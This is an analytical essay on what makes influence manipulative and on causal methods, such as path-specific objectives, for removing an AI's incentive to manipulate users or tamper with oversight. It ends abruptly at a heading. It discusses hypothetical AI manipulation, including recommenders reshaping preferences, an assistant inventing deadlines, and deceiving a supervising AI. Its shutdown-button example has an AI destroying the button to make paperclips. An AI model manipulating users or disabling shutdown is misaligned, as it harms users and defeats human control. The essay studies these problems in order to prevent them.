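Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) makes autonomy depend on three things, which Burra (2016) sets out in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*: suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Coercion and manipulation violate independence by subjecting one person's will to another's. Suppose either a landslide or a rival shopkeeper blocks the road to the only shop with red shoes. The shopper has the same options in both cases and reasons about them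 equally well. On Raz's account, the shopkeeper invades her autonomy but the landslide need not, because autonomy depends partly on what caused her situation.

This covers a kind of influence that the other accounts tend to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes Joel Rudinow's example of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist on duty isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules require her to admit him when the officer asks. The man has arranged her situation so that accurate beliefs and sound reasoning lead her to do what he wants.

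Taken literally, though, independence rules out too much, because a great deal of acceptable conduct, such as outlawing dangerous driving, deliberately limits other people's options. Raz replies that coercion matters partly because it can express an insult by treating the person as if she were not autonomous, and that coercion by an ideal liberal state would not express this. The reply is plausible, but a causal graph doesn't show what an act expresses. It is also unclear whether a recommendation system is more like the shopkeeper or the landslide if it hides the red shoes because doing so raised profits in past trials, and nobody intended that.

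### What makes an influence manipulative

Theories of manipulation can answer that question more directly, because some of them require no hostile intention. Besides the accounts already discussed, which are based on trickery, pressure and bypassing reason, one account defines manipulation as hidden influence and another defines it as a kind of indifference. A designer would have something different to protect under each account.

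| Account | What it protects | A question to ask about a message |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | The route through her reasoning | Does it work by going around her reasoning? |
| Trickery | The quality of her beliefs, attention and emotions | Does it make any of them faulty? |
| Pressure | The costs she faces for each option | Does it make refusing more costly? |
| Hidden influence | Her awareness of the influence | Would it still work if she knew how it worked? |
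| Indifference | The influencer's grounds for choosing the message | Would the influencer have sent it even if it revealed no reasons? |

One account says that an influence fails to respect a person's autonomy when it bypasses her reason. If the bypassing has to be complete, almost nothing qualifies except hypnosis and a kind of subliminal advertising that is more effective in fiction than in reality. If any non-rational influence counts, the account includes graphic warnings that tell smokers nothing new and wearing a good suit to an interview. A better test is whether the influence makes the person's deliberation worse. Massimo Renzo, whose work the entry on manipulation discusses, argues that manipulators exploit a person's own efforts to respond to reasons so that those efforts fall short. By this test, a picture of a diseased lung respects a smoker's autonomy if it makes a real danger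 as vivid as it should be. But it is hard to say which reasons she should respond to, since the reasons she actually has may differ from those she thinks she has.

On the trickery account, which Robert Noggle proposed in 1996, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can fall short too, so an influencer can trick someone without lying. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling her about real, recent crashes.

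Theorists disagree about whose standards determine whether influence is manipulative. A salesman who sincerely believes in a useless tonic gives his customers a false belief, but by his own standards he tricks nobody. Judging him by his own standards separates manipulation from honest error. Applying this test to a machine requires finding out what the machine represents as true.

Nagging is a counterexample here too, since a teenager can nag a parent for a phone without causing any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025, Noggle replied that this kind of pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. That explanation fits a parent who gives in and immediately regrets it, but it fits less well if the parent, like the nagged shopper, calmly decides that giving in is worth it for some peace.

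*Pressure.* Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor has made refusing less attractive. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation, since Iago can manipulate Othello without it. Making an option less attractive isn't always manipulative either. A shop that ends its sale on Friday makes it more expensive to wait until Saturday. According to Rudinow, pressure becomes manipulative when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. The doctor may be relying on the patient's fear of displeasing him, while the sale need not rely on any weakness.

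Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that a person isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Alan Strudler similarly describes it as changing behaviour through a chain of events that works only because the target doesn't know about it. His description suggests an experiment in which the influence is repeated with an explanation of how it works. A surgeon might tell one patient that 90 per cent of people survive an operation, and tell another the same thing but explain that patients are less likely to agree when they hear that 10 per cent die. If the second patient is much less likely to consent, the surgeon was relying on the first patient's ignorance of this effect.

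The teenager would pass this test, because the parent knows what is going on. Radim Belohrad tries to save the account by requiring only that the manipulator's intention be hidden, but the teenager's intention is obvious. Carroll and colleagues have a better reply. They argue that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. On this view, the teenager coerces the parent. This stretches the word "coercion", which usually implies that the victim has no acceptable alternative. It also means that an agent trained only to avoid hidden influence could still nag people constantly, so the designer would need a separate rule against that.

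*Indifference.* Michael Klenk holds that a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals reasons for the target to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. This places the fault on the influencer's side of the graph rather than the shopper's. On Klenk's account, a platform manipulates people if it tries out thousands of notifications and keeps whichever ones bring people back, regardless of whether they give people a reason to come back. This is so even if the platform has no wish to deceive anyone. The software that hides the red shoes would be manipulative for the same reason.

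The account has trouble with an indifferent agent that behaves well. A sales program might optimize only for revenue, in a shop where presenting balanced facts happens to bring in the most money. The shopper hears exactly what a respectful adviser would have told her, so it seems odd to say that the program manipulated her. A defender can reply that her good treatment was luck, and that the program will drop the balanced facts as soon as something else sells better. This is a good reason to use Klenk's test when judging an agent, but a weaker reason to condemn the particular message.

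Since every account has counterexamples, some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, none essential, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, defining manipulation often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem.

Sarah Buss questions whether manipulation conflicts with autonomy. She argues that people who have been manipulated still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all such influence, since it is common in courtship. One reply is that false beliefs make it harder for someone to achieve ends she has set for herself, even if the choice remains hers. Courtship that both people welcome may respect their autonomy, in which case it isn't manipulation in the sense used here.

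In some cases, manipulation seems to serve autonomy. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, a woman has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Perhaps the friend was right to do it, but most people would still think it better to have helped her without manipulation, if possible. An agent that only wanted people to end up as autonomous as possible would see no reason to regret the manipulation.

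### Four features for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but they don't settle on a definition.

A system has an **incentive** to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. An influence diagram shows this as a path from the system's decision to its goal through a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. For example, a recommender that maximises viewing time could steer people into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the hours they have already spent on it. Systems that plan further ahead have more such opportunities, since no one becomes addicted from a single recommendation. But a system may never learn to exploit an incentive, and it may also manipulate people without one, as when a language model imitates manipulative dialogue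 from its training data.

**Intent** concerns why the system takes a route. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, without claiming that it has a mind. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. If a recommender finds another way to keep people watching after engineers block the first, it looks as though the influence was part of a plan. Requiring intent avoids counting a system as a manipulator because it tried a harmful message once at random, but auditors then have to measure something that researchers don't yet agree how to measure. The requirement may also be too demanding, since Marcia Baron argues that even human manipulators need not be aware of their intention and may be reckless about how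 they get their way.

**Covertness** is a property of the route itself. A route is covert if the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. It is awkward to measure, because people may be wrong about what a system did to them, and asking whether it changed their behaviour encourages them to say yes. It is also unclear which kind of ignorance should count. For example, a person may realise that she is talking to a program but not know what its developers trained it to maximise.

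**Harm** concerns the result. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. This requires a baseline, and if the baseline is how she was before, a news service harms her by informing her. Some writers count bypassed deliberation as a harm in itself, which makes harm depend on the causal route as well as the result.

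Incentive and intent are not enough by themselves to identify manipulation. A tutoring program, like Byrnes's teacher, has to try to change what a student believes. Some researchers would class all intentional influence as manipulation, but Carroll and colleagues object that this would include the tutor's influence, even if the student had asked for its help. Requiring harm as well would exclude the tutor. It could also exclude the shop assistant that always predicts which colour of shoes a shopper wants and pressures her into buying them, if harm depends only on which shoes she takes home.

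## Tracing whose choice an outcome comes from

A designer could set aside the definition of manipulation and ask instead whose choice an outcome was. To answer this, we need to know whether the outcome depends more on the shopper's decision or on somebody else's. It isn't enough that her decision caused the outcome, because a manipulated person's decision is still a cause of what she does. The shopper who buys blue shoes to stop the nagging has decided to buy them, and if we intervened to change her decision to red, she would leave with red shoes. Her decision is a cause of what she buys whichever message she gets in the shoe shop, from balanced facts to pressure.

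In 2017, the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a way to compare the two. They were writing about free will and moral responsibility but meant their method to apply to causes of any kind. In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick set out the method in detail and then criticise it.

### Danny, Manny and the goddess Diana

Deery and Nahmias use a case that Alfred Mele devised. Danny's parents conceive him in the ordinary way. Thirty years later, he finds a wallet on a deserted street with $500 and the owner's ID in it. He sees good reasons both to keep the money and to return it, deliberates, and keeps it. Danny lives in a *deterministic* world, where earlier events and the laws of nature make every later event certain, including this theft.

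Manny's life is the same as Danny's, except that the goddess Diana arranged it. She wanted the theft to happen, and she knew enough about her deterministic world to work out which zygote would grow into a man who would decide to keep the money on that day. She put that zygote together atom by atom and then did not intervene again.

Nothing in Manny's psychology distinguishes him from Danny. His case is also difficult for historical accounts of autonomy, because he never had any other values to lose, unlike Beth, who lost values she had formed herself.

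Some philosophers use the case to argue that determinism rules out free will. They say that Manny isn't free and that there is no relevant difference between him and Danny, so Danny isn't free either. Michael McKenna prefers to reply that Manny is free. He thinks that whenever someone names a condition that Danny meets and Manny doesn't, a critic can rewrite the story so that Manny meets it too. Deery and Nahmias think they have found a difference that will survive such rewriting: Danny, unlike Manny, is the *causal source* of his theft.

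### Comparing two causes

To find the causal source of Manny's theft, we start with three variables: Diana's decision, Manny's decision, and whether he keeps the money. Both decisions are causes. If we set Manny's decision to "return it", he returns the wallet, and if we set Diana's decision to "don't bother", the theft doesn't happen. We therefore have to compare how dependable the two causal relations are, and Deery and Nahmias use two measures for this.

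To measure a cause's *reliability*, we hold the circumstances fixed, intervene to give the cause different values, and see how many of those values let us correctly predict the outcome. Its *robustness* is the range of circumstances over which the prediction still works. (The term "robustness" is Marius Usher's, and Tierney and Glick use a different one.) The causal source is the cause that does best on both measures, and two causes can tie.

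Diana's and Manny's decisions are equally reliable, since knowing either one tells us whether the theft happens. The table compares their robustness in a few circumstances. The rain and the police officer come from Tierney and Glick. The phone call comes from Deery and Nahmias, and Torek retells it in *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*.

| Change in circumstances | Does Danny's decision still lead to the theft? | Does Manny's, leaving Diana out? | Does Diana's? |
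|---|---|---|---|
| It rains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A police officer appears | No | No | Yes |
| His sister calls with exciting news | No | No | Yes |

The phone call would not break the link between Diana's decision and Manny's theft, because she would have foreseen it and arranged for Manny to turn off his phone earlier in the day. Her decision is therefore a more robust cause of the theft than his own, which makes her its source. Danny has nobody like Diana in his past. Countless events before his birth helped cause his theft, but small changes in circumstances would have broken the connection, so his own decision is the source.

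In an ordinary chain of causes, an early link can't be more robust than a later link it works through, because anything that breaks the later link breaks the whole chain. An earlier cause can be more robust than a later one only if it would adjust to keep the outcome the same. People with plans do this, and so do some machines, but weather and zygotes don't. The method therefore detects influence by someone who would have found another way to the outcome if the first had failed.

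Usher, who published a rival account in 2018, thinks Diana fails this test. As Tierney and Glick report his view, she acted thirty years before the theft, so if we now make it rain on the day, she can't respond. Tierney and Glick reply that this confuses adding rain to Manny's world after Diana has acted with considering a different world in which it was always going to rain. They say we test robustness by considering the different world, where Diana would have planned for the rain. Their reply seems right for a goddess who can foresee everything, but Usher's version of the test would give the right answer for a manipulator who can't foresee rain.

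The police officer example also depends on timing. If the officer appears while Danny is still deliberating, Danny may decide to return the wallet, and then his conduct still follows his decision perfectly. The officer breaks the link between decision and conduct only if he appears after Danny has decided. A designer who applies this method to a shopper therefore has to specify when the shopper decides, and an earlier moment will make her look less like the source of the outcome than a later one.

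### The mafia boss and the assassin

Tierney and Glick mainly object that reliability and robustness can favour different people. For example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin decides to poison the enemy's dinner on a Thursday evening, and does so.

The assassin's decision is more reliable. She can choose the method, the day and the hour, and each choice predicts how the murder will go. The boss can choose only whether to hire an assassin and which one. But the boss's decision is more robust. An assassin who was killing for fun might give up if she caught a cold or her favourite film came on television. A hired assassin would carry on, and if she failed, the boss could hire another. Deery and Nahmias don't say how to weigh one measure against the other, so we can't use their method to identify the source of the murder.

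Tierney and Glick consider several ways to settle this. One is to require that a source score highest on both measures, but then neither the boss nor the assassin is a source. Deery and Nahmias hold that a person is free and responsible only if she is the source of what she does, so nobody would be responsible for the murder. This is hard to accept, especially since the boss and the assassin would each have been responsible if they had acted alone.

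If winning on one measure is enough, both are sources, which sounds much better. But Manny ties with Diana on reliability, so he would be a source too. That would remove the difference between him and Danny, which was the reason for introducing sources.

Deery and Nahmias could instead give one measure priority. Prioritizing reliability would make only the assassin responsible, merely because she had more ways to carry out the murder, while prioritizing robustness would make only the boss responsible. Tierney and Glick test the priority of robustness with a car crash that wouldn't have happened without both a distracted driver and a pothole. The pothole might lead to a crash in a wider range of conditions than the driver's distraction would, which would make the pothole the source and free the driver from blame. Restricting the test to people doesn't help, because a careful truck driver whose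 heavy vehicle made the crash worse could also be a more robust cause than the distracted driver.

They make the same complaint about Usher's account, which ties responsibility to how robustly a person's beliefs and intentions lead to an outcome. Usher lets responsibility vary by degree, but the careful truck driver would still be more responsible than the distracted one.

Deery and Nahmias also suggest that being a source might be a matter of degree. The assassin could then be less of a source than the boss and still not be excused. But Manny's decision is just as reliable and robust as Danny's, so they would be sources to the same degree, and there would again be no difference between them. If the degrees had to add up to 100 per cent, Diana's share would reduce Manny's. But then any additional cause, however slight, would reduce everyone's responsibility, whereas many philosophers think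 that several people can each be fully responsible for something they do together. Torek similarly objects that the strongest source need not be the only one.

Finally, a defender could say that we have described the assassin's decision too narrowly, since it includes her reasons, one of which is that the boss is paying her. If we include this reason, her decision becomes as robust as his, and since it is also more reliable, she alone is the source and the boss is not responsible. Tierney and Glick add that it would be circular to use a theory of free will to decide what belongs in "her decision" when the model is meant to determine who acts freely.

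Most of these drawbacks concern blame, which a designer can leave to the courts. An assistant can respect a shopper without knowing whether she would deserve blame for buying ugly shoes. Tierney and Glick themselves think the method is useful for finding where to intervene to change an outcome. But the designer still needs to rank the causes, so the conflict between the two measures remains.

### Taking away the planner

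Derk Pereboom replaces the manipulator with a machine that came about by chance, or with a force field that happens to alter someone's brain in the same way. He thinks the victim is no freer in these cases. Deery and Nahmias disagree because a random force field has no plan to adjust, so it isn't a robust cause of what the victim later does. On their view, the victim is the source of his act. As Tierney and Glick describe it, Deery and Nahmias also hold that if Diana can't ensure the theft, Manny is in the same position as Danny. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) discusses views of this kind, on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's freedom.

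This answer is uncomfortable for anyone worried about software. Suppose a recommender changes what people want as a side effect of training, without planning to and without adapting if the change fails to happen. On Deery and Nahmias's account, it is like the force field, and each user remains the source of what she now chooses, which may not reassure a user whose wants have changed. The account addresses the worry much better when a recommender finds a new way to keep people watching after engineers block the old one, because its influence is then robust in the same sense as Diana's.

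Deery and Nahmias later argued in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that nobody in our universe could do what Diana does, even if the universe is deterministic. Suppose you set up 5,000 dominoes so that the last one will switch on a "Happy New Year" sign in 500 seconds. As you push the first domino, radiation from a solar flare leaves the sun. It reaches the earth 500 seconds later and disables the switch. You couldn't have known about the flare, because no information travels faster than light.

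Diana has the same problem over thirty years. If a civilisation 30 light-years away sends us a message on the day she makes the zygote, it will arrive just before the theft, and Manny may stay at home to watch the news. Determinism doesn't make a world predictable to anyone inside it. Defenders of the original argument can reply that Diana only has to be imaginable, since her role in the argument is to make determinism vivid. Deery and Nahmias answer that a story with the wrong physics misrepresents determinism, and that we have no reason to trust our intuitions about manipulators unlike any we could meet.

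They also discuss a manipulator who watches her victim and steps in whenever he strays from the plan. The speed of light doesn't rule her out, because she doesn't have to predict far ahead. Torek notes that if Diana kept intervening like this, she would beat her victim on reliability as well as robustness. An AI system that talks to the same person every day and remembers what worked is much more like this manipulator than like the goddess. The method should therefore give clearer results for such a system than for the case that inspired it.

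### How people judge such cases

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary judgements follow this pattern. Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, told 78 adults about a government that destroys its country's farm machinery and food stores. Hungry industrial workers then raid a village, stealing food and killing people. The government causes the shortage on purpose to provoke the raid in one version, and by accident in the other. The workers know nothing of this in either version. Participants still blamed them less when the government had planned the raid (an average rating of 4.35, against 5.32 for the accident).

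A second study, with 334 people, kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. Blame averaged 3.89 when they attacked the village the government had in mind and 4.27 when they attacked another one. The difference is small, but we would expect it if people care about whether an outcome matches somebody's plan.

In the last study, 300 people read one of four such stories. Those asked whether the planner *made* the others act agreed more when the planner had acted on purpose (5.27 against 3.51), while those asked whether the *situation* caused the act gave similar ratings either way. In several of the studies, the change in causal judgements statistically explained part of the fall in blame. Phillips and Shaw also tested whether people blamed the workers less simply because they blamed the planner more, and found no good evidence for it.

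Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments with 480 people each to find out which features of manipulation affect these attributions. In one of the six stories, a tourist on a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks a table into a man called Cedric, who dies. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than be scalded.

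Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Across the six stories, the average rating for "exercised free will" was 2.64 for the manipulated person and 5.62 for the person in the comparison story. For "caused the death", the averages were 4.52 and 6.03. People tended to deny that the manipulated person acted freely but leaned towards agreeing that he caused the death. This supports the earlier point that "her decision caused it" is too weak.

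In the seventh experiment, the planner intended the death in every version. In some versions the planner bypassed the other person's reasoning, for example with the drug. In others the planner changed the person's surroundings, knowing how he would reason about them. When the other person also intended the death, his ratings averaged 2.78 for free will and 4.57 for causation with bypassing, compared with 5.23 and 5.66 without it. The planner's intention had a much smaller effect by itself. In the sixth experiment, which involved no bypassing, it lowered a combined rating of the other person's responsibility only from 5.44 to 4.87.

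This is hard to explain by sources alone, since the seventh experiment varied the route and kept the planner's intention the same. Murray and Lombrozo explain their results by robustness, arguing that a planner's intention strengthens the planner's connection to the outcome and weakens the other person's. That may be part of the explanation, but a designer could equally conclude that people care both about who planned an influence and about whether it goes through someone's reasoning.

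Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked similar questions about AI. Participants from Britain and the United States read about a person and an AI system whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each had caused the losses. In one study, with about 160 participants, the person instructed the AI. In another of the same size, the AI instructed the person.

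| Who instructs whom | Instruction | Causal rating of the instructor | Causal rating of the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person instructs AI | Make money by hacking banks | 82 | 62 |
| Person instructs AI | Make money | 51 | 80 |
| AI instructs person | Make money by hacking banks | 56 | 84 |
| AI instructs person | Make money | 27 | 93 |

When the instruction included the hacking, participants saw the person as the main cause, whether the person gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think an AI has little freedom to depart from its instructions, while a person can always refuse. In a further study, adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the ratings of the user but left those of the AI largely unchanged.

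An AI that openly tells someone to rob a bank isn't manipulating him, so these ratings don't show that people would overlook a manipulative AI. They do suggest some caution about using human judges to decide whose choice an outcome was, because judges may miss an AI's influence on a person if they tend to see her as the cause whenever she could have refused. All three groups of researchers also asked about fictional crimes, and someone can deserve full blame for a crime even if another person wronged her by talking her into it.

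### Letting her be the source

An assistant given the preference "let her be the source of her choice" would need a list of the possible sources, including itself and its developer. It would also need a range of circumstances to test them in, since a cause can look robust if we consider only rainy days and fragile if we also consider phone calls. And it would have to predict its own behaviour in circumstances that never arise, because its influence is robust only if it would have tried something else had they arisen.

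Such a preference would have some value. Imagine an assistant that wants to sell blue shoes. It starts with facts, tries flattery if they fail, and invents a deadline if flattery fails too. If the facts are enough to persuade a shopper, an inspector who reads the conversation will find nothing objectionable. But because the assistant was aiming for that sale, she would have bought blue shoes in almost any mood, which makes the assistant a strong candidate for the source of the outcome.

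But Byrnes's teacher would also look like a source, because she keeps trying new explanations until her pupil understands. Comparing how dependable the causes are doesn't distinguish her persistence from the salesman's.

Delegation is even harder. A shopper who tells an assistant to find her blue shoes is in the position of the mafia boss. Her request is the more robust cause, because the assistant will try other shops if the first has sold out, but the assistant's decisions are the more reliable cause, because they determine the shop, style and price. Neither cause is best on both measures, so the preference doesn't settle this case, even though it is one of the most ordinary things people ask an assistant to do.

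The designer must also decide which variable counts as "her choice". If it is her decision at the till, she counts as the source of the purchase after almost any single message, even a burst of nagging, because the later link in the causal chain counts as the source unless someone would have adjusted their actions to keep the outcome the same. This is hardly better than saying that her decision caused the purchase.

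If it is the want she arrived with, the preference works well against fixed pressure toward blue, because her want then makes no difference to what she buys. But the preference fails against the assistant that always predicts her want correctly and presses her toward it. Her purchase matches her want more often under this pressure than under balanced facts, so her want is a more dependable cause of what she buys. The assistant's message predicts the purchase as well as her want does, but no better, so she still counts as a source.

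The designer could require her to be the only source of the outcome, which would rule out this assistant. It would also rule out a clerk who gives her whatever she asks for, because what he hands over predicts what she takes home at least as well as her request does, and better if he sometimes mishears. The clerk acts on a choice she has already made, while the assistant's pressure changes how she makes it. To distinguish them, the preference has to take into account where the other party intervenes between her want and her purchase.

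## Writing an objective in which some routes do not count

An objective can exclude some causal routes by leaving their effects out of the score. The assistant still predicts everything its message would do, but it gets no credit for effects that reach the goal along a forbidden arrow of the causal graph. Before writing such an objective, a designer has to know which variables the assistant would benefit from influencing.

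### Finding the incentive to influence

An agent's incentive to influence a variable is called an *instrumental control incentive*. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for influence diagrams with a single decision, a graph allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forward) from the decision, through the variable, to the goal.

An agent has an incentive to influence a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable affects its goal. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) criticises an older definition that required only the second condition. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of doing so. The paper focuses instead on what the agent can use to reach its goal. In its example, a lecturer who wants good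 test results is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects results, so the lecturer has an incentive to influence attendance. Illness among the students also affects results, but the lecturer has no incentive to influence it because the decision can't change who falls ill.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a Causal Perspective*, explain the definition behind the criterion with a thought experiment. Split the agent's decision into two copies, one that affects the world only through the variable X and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes how well the agent does, the agent has an incentive to influence X. In symbols, the test is whether

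E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the agent's utility, E is the expected value when the agent follows its best policy, and d is some other decision it could have made. If the agent has several best policies, the inequality must hold for each of them, though d may differ.

In the shoe shop, an assistant whose objective is to sell blue shoes does best by pressing the shopper toward blue, which sells them with probability 0.95. If we keep this message but replace her choice with the one she would have made if the assistant had said nothing, the probability falls to 0.50. The assistant therefore has an incentive to influence her choice. An assistant whose objective is her satisfaction also has this incentive. It does best by pressing her toward what it predicts she wants, and its score falls from 0.95 to 0.60 when we replace her choice in the same way.

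A path in the graph shows only that an incentive is possible. Suppose the assistant wants to sell blue shoes, can't tell what any shopper wants, and can only stay silent or give balanced facts. The path from message through reasoning and choice to the sale still exists, but the shopper buys blue half the time either way, so the assistant gains nothing by changing how the shopper reasons. If there is no path, there is no incentive whatever the probabilities are, so a designer with a correct graph can rule the incentive out without knowing them.

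A person's preferences usually lie on such a path. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, point out that a person has to see a system's output before she can rate it, so the output can change her preferences first. Her preferences then affect her rating. The same is true of likes, purchases and any other score that depends on how a person responds, even if she uses the system only once.

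Better supervision doesn't remove the path from the system's behaviour, through the person's preferences, to the system's score. A second AI system could warn her about misleading answers, or engineers could show her what is going on inside the first system. Either might make her much harder to fool. But the second system's advice would also lie on that path, which gives the first system an incentive to deceive the second as well.

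Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding their recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, rather than the clicks it receives. Changing her opinions would then not increase its reward, because the new opinions have no arrow to the reward in the causal diagram.

### Delicate state

Designers would not want to do this to every variable, since a recommender should presumably be able to earn a user's loyalty by giving her good service. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) therefore divides the world into *delicate state* and *robust state*. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. The paper's example is a person's political beliefs.

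They list several reasons why a reward might be hard to write. There may be no proper ranking of political beliefs, or it may be wrong for a company to adopt one. Even if a ranking exists, we may not trust the designers to describe it. The law may forbid the reward, since a trading program that aims at a certain market price may be manipulating the market. Sometimes people separate roles on purpose, as when they ask judges to apply the law and ignore the political consequences. And if the delicate state is the machinery that computes the reward, an agent that tampers with it may also disable the penalty for tampering.

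Leaving the delicate state out of the reward isn't enough, since a recommender that earns reward only for clicks can still gain by changing people's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues remove that gain without saying which beliefs people should have. (This protects the beliefs only if influence that isn't aimed at them is unlikely to harm them, a condition called *stability*.)

In the shoe shop, the shopper's preference is the obvious candidate for delicate state. But nagging can get her to buy blue shoes while she still prefers red ones, so an objective that protected only her preference would still reward nagging. To prevent this, a designer could treat her choice as delicate too, or cut only the arrow from message to choice that bypasses her reasoning. The second option requires a way to cut single arrows as well as whole variables.

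### Path-specific effects

The method comes from work on how treatments and exposures cause their effects. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives a medical example. Giving up smoking lowers the risk of a heart attack, and some of the benefit may come from lower blood pressure. In 1992, Robins and Greenland measured the rest of the benefit by comparing a person's risk if she gives up with her risk if she carries on, while holding her blood pressure in both cases at what it would have been had she carried on. Any remaining difference must have come by other routes.

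Judea Pearl's 2001 paper *Direct and Indirect Effects* extended this idea to any set of arrows. To calculate a *path-specific effect*, we choose a default action and an alternative, and mark which arrows are open. Then we work forward through the graph, computing each variable from its causes. If the arrow from a cause is open, we use the cause's current value, and if it is closed, we use the value the cause would have had under the default action. The path-specific effect is the change in the outcome when we switch from the default to the alternative in this altered model.

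So if we close the arrow from the shopper's want to her reasoning, then in the model she reasons with the want she would have had if the assistant had taken the default action, rather than with no want at all.

### The objective

A *path-specific objective* tells the agent to choose the action with the best path-specific effect on its goal. For the case where the designer protects a delicate state Z, we can write the definition of Farquhar and colleagues as

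score(a) = SE(a, ā; U, ε) = U(a, Z(ā), π, ε) − U(ā, Z(ā), π, ε)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| a | The action under consideration | Balanced facts |
| ā | The default action | Silence |
| SE | The effect of a, compared with ā, along the open arrows only | The effect that doesn't depend on changing her want |
| U | The agent's total reward | 1 if she gets the colour she wants, otherwise 0 |
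| Z | The delicate state, now and later | What she wants |
| Z(ā) | The values Z would have if the agent took the default action | What she would want after silence |
| π | The policy that the calculation assumes for the agent's later actions | What the assistant will say next |
| ε | Background factors outside the model | Her mood, her budget, the weather |

The first term is the reward in an imaginary world where the agent takes action a but the delicate state develops as if the agent had taken ā. The second is the ordinary reward for ā, which is the same for every candidate action, so the agent can ignore it and rank actions by the first term, averaged over the background factors. The formula includes the policy π because the criterion for incentives applies to one decision at a time. In a long conversation, the assistant scores its next message while taking its later behaviour as given.

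In the altered model, no path runs from the action through Z to the goal, so by Everitt and colleagues' criterion the agent has no incentive to influence Z. It may still change Z as a side effect. *Counterfactual control incentives* makes this point about a similarly redesigned recommender, whose posts can still change a user's opinions.

Harms's stopgap of penalising any change in a person's values differs from a path-specific objective. Ward and colleagues call such penalties *impact measures*. They explain that an agent with an impact measure tries not to influence people's preferences, whereas an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to influence them. The agent with an impact measure therefore has a reason to keep a user from developing new interests, since they would move her preferences away from the baseline. The agent with a path-specific objective has no reason to encourage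 or prevent those interests.

### An earlier version, with a shutdown button

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had published a similar objective in 2016, in the post *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Taylor credits the original idea to Chris Olah, another AI researcher, and says the post helps formalise it. In the main example, an AI chooses one of four actions, and its utility depends on whether someone has pressed its shutdown button.

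| Action | Final state of the button | Utility if nobody has pressed it | Utility if someone has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Not pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, after which the AI gets shut down | Pressed | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Not pressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser compares what it would get from each action (0, 5, 0 and 9) and destroys the button. Taylor's AI must ignore its effect on the button. It forms an expectation about the button's state from its own usual behaviour, then picks the action that would be best if that state were already settled.

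No action remains the best one if this AI always takes it. If it always makes ten paperclips, the button always ends up pressed, and shutting down would score higher. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would score higher. Taylor shows that the AI must choose at random between these two actions. If p is the probability that the button ends up pressed, shutting down scores 10p and making ten paperclips scores 10(1 − p). These scores are equal when p is ½, so the AI must choose each action half the time. Each then scores 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5.

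The AI therefore leaves the button alone, as its designer hoped. But the real utility of both its actions is 0, because it makes paperclips only when this will get the button pressed and shuts down only when nobody has asked it to. An AI that ignores a channel has no reason to tamper with it, but also can't plan sensibly around it.

Farquhar and colleagues extend Taylor's method to many time steps and let the designer choose the default separately from what the agent usually does. In the button example, this removes the need to choose at random. If the default is shutting down, the AI plans as if the button were unpressed and makes ten paperclips. If the default is making ten paperclips, it plans as if the button were pressed and shuts down. It has no reason to touch the button in either case, but the choice of default determines whether it makes paperclips or shuts down.

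### The objective in the shoe shop

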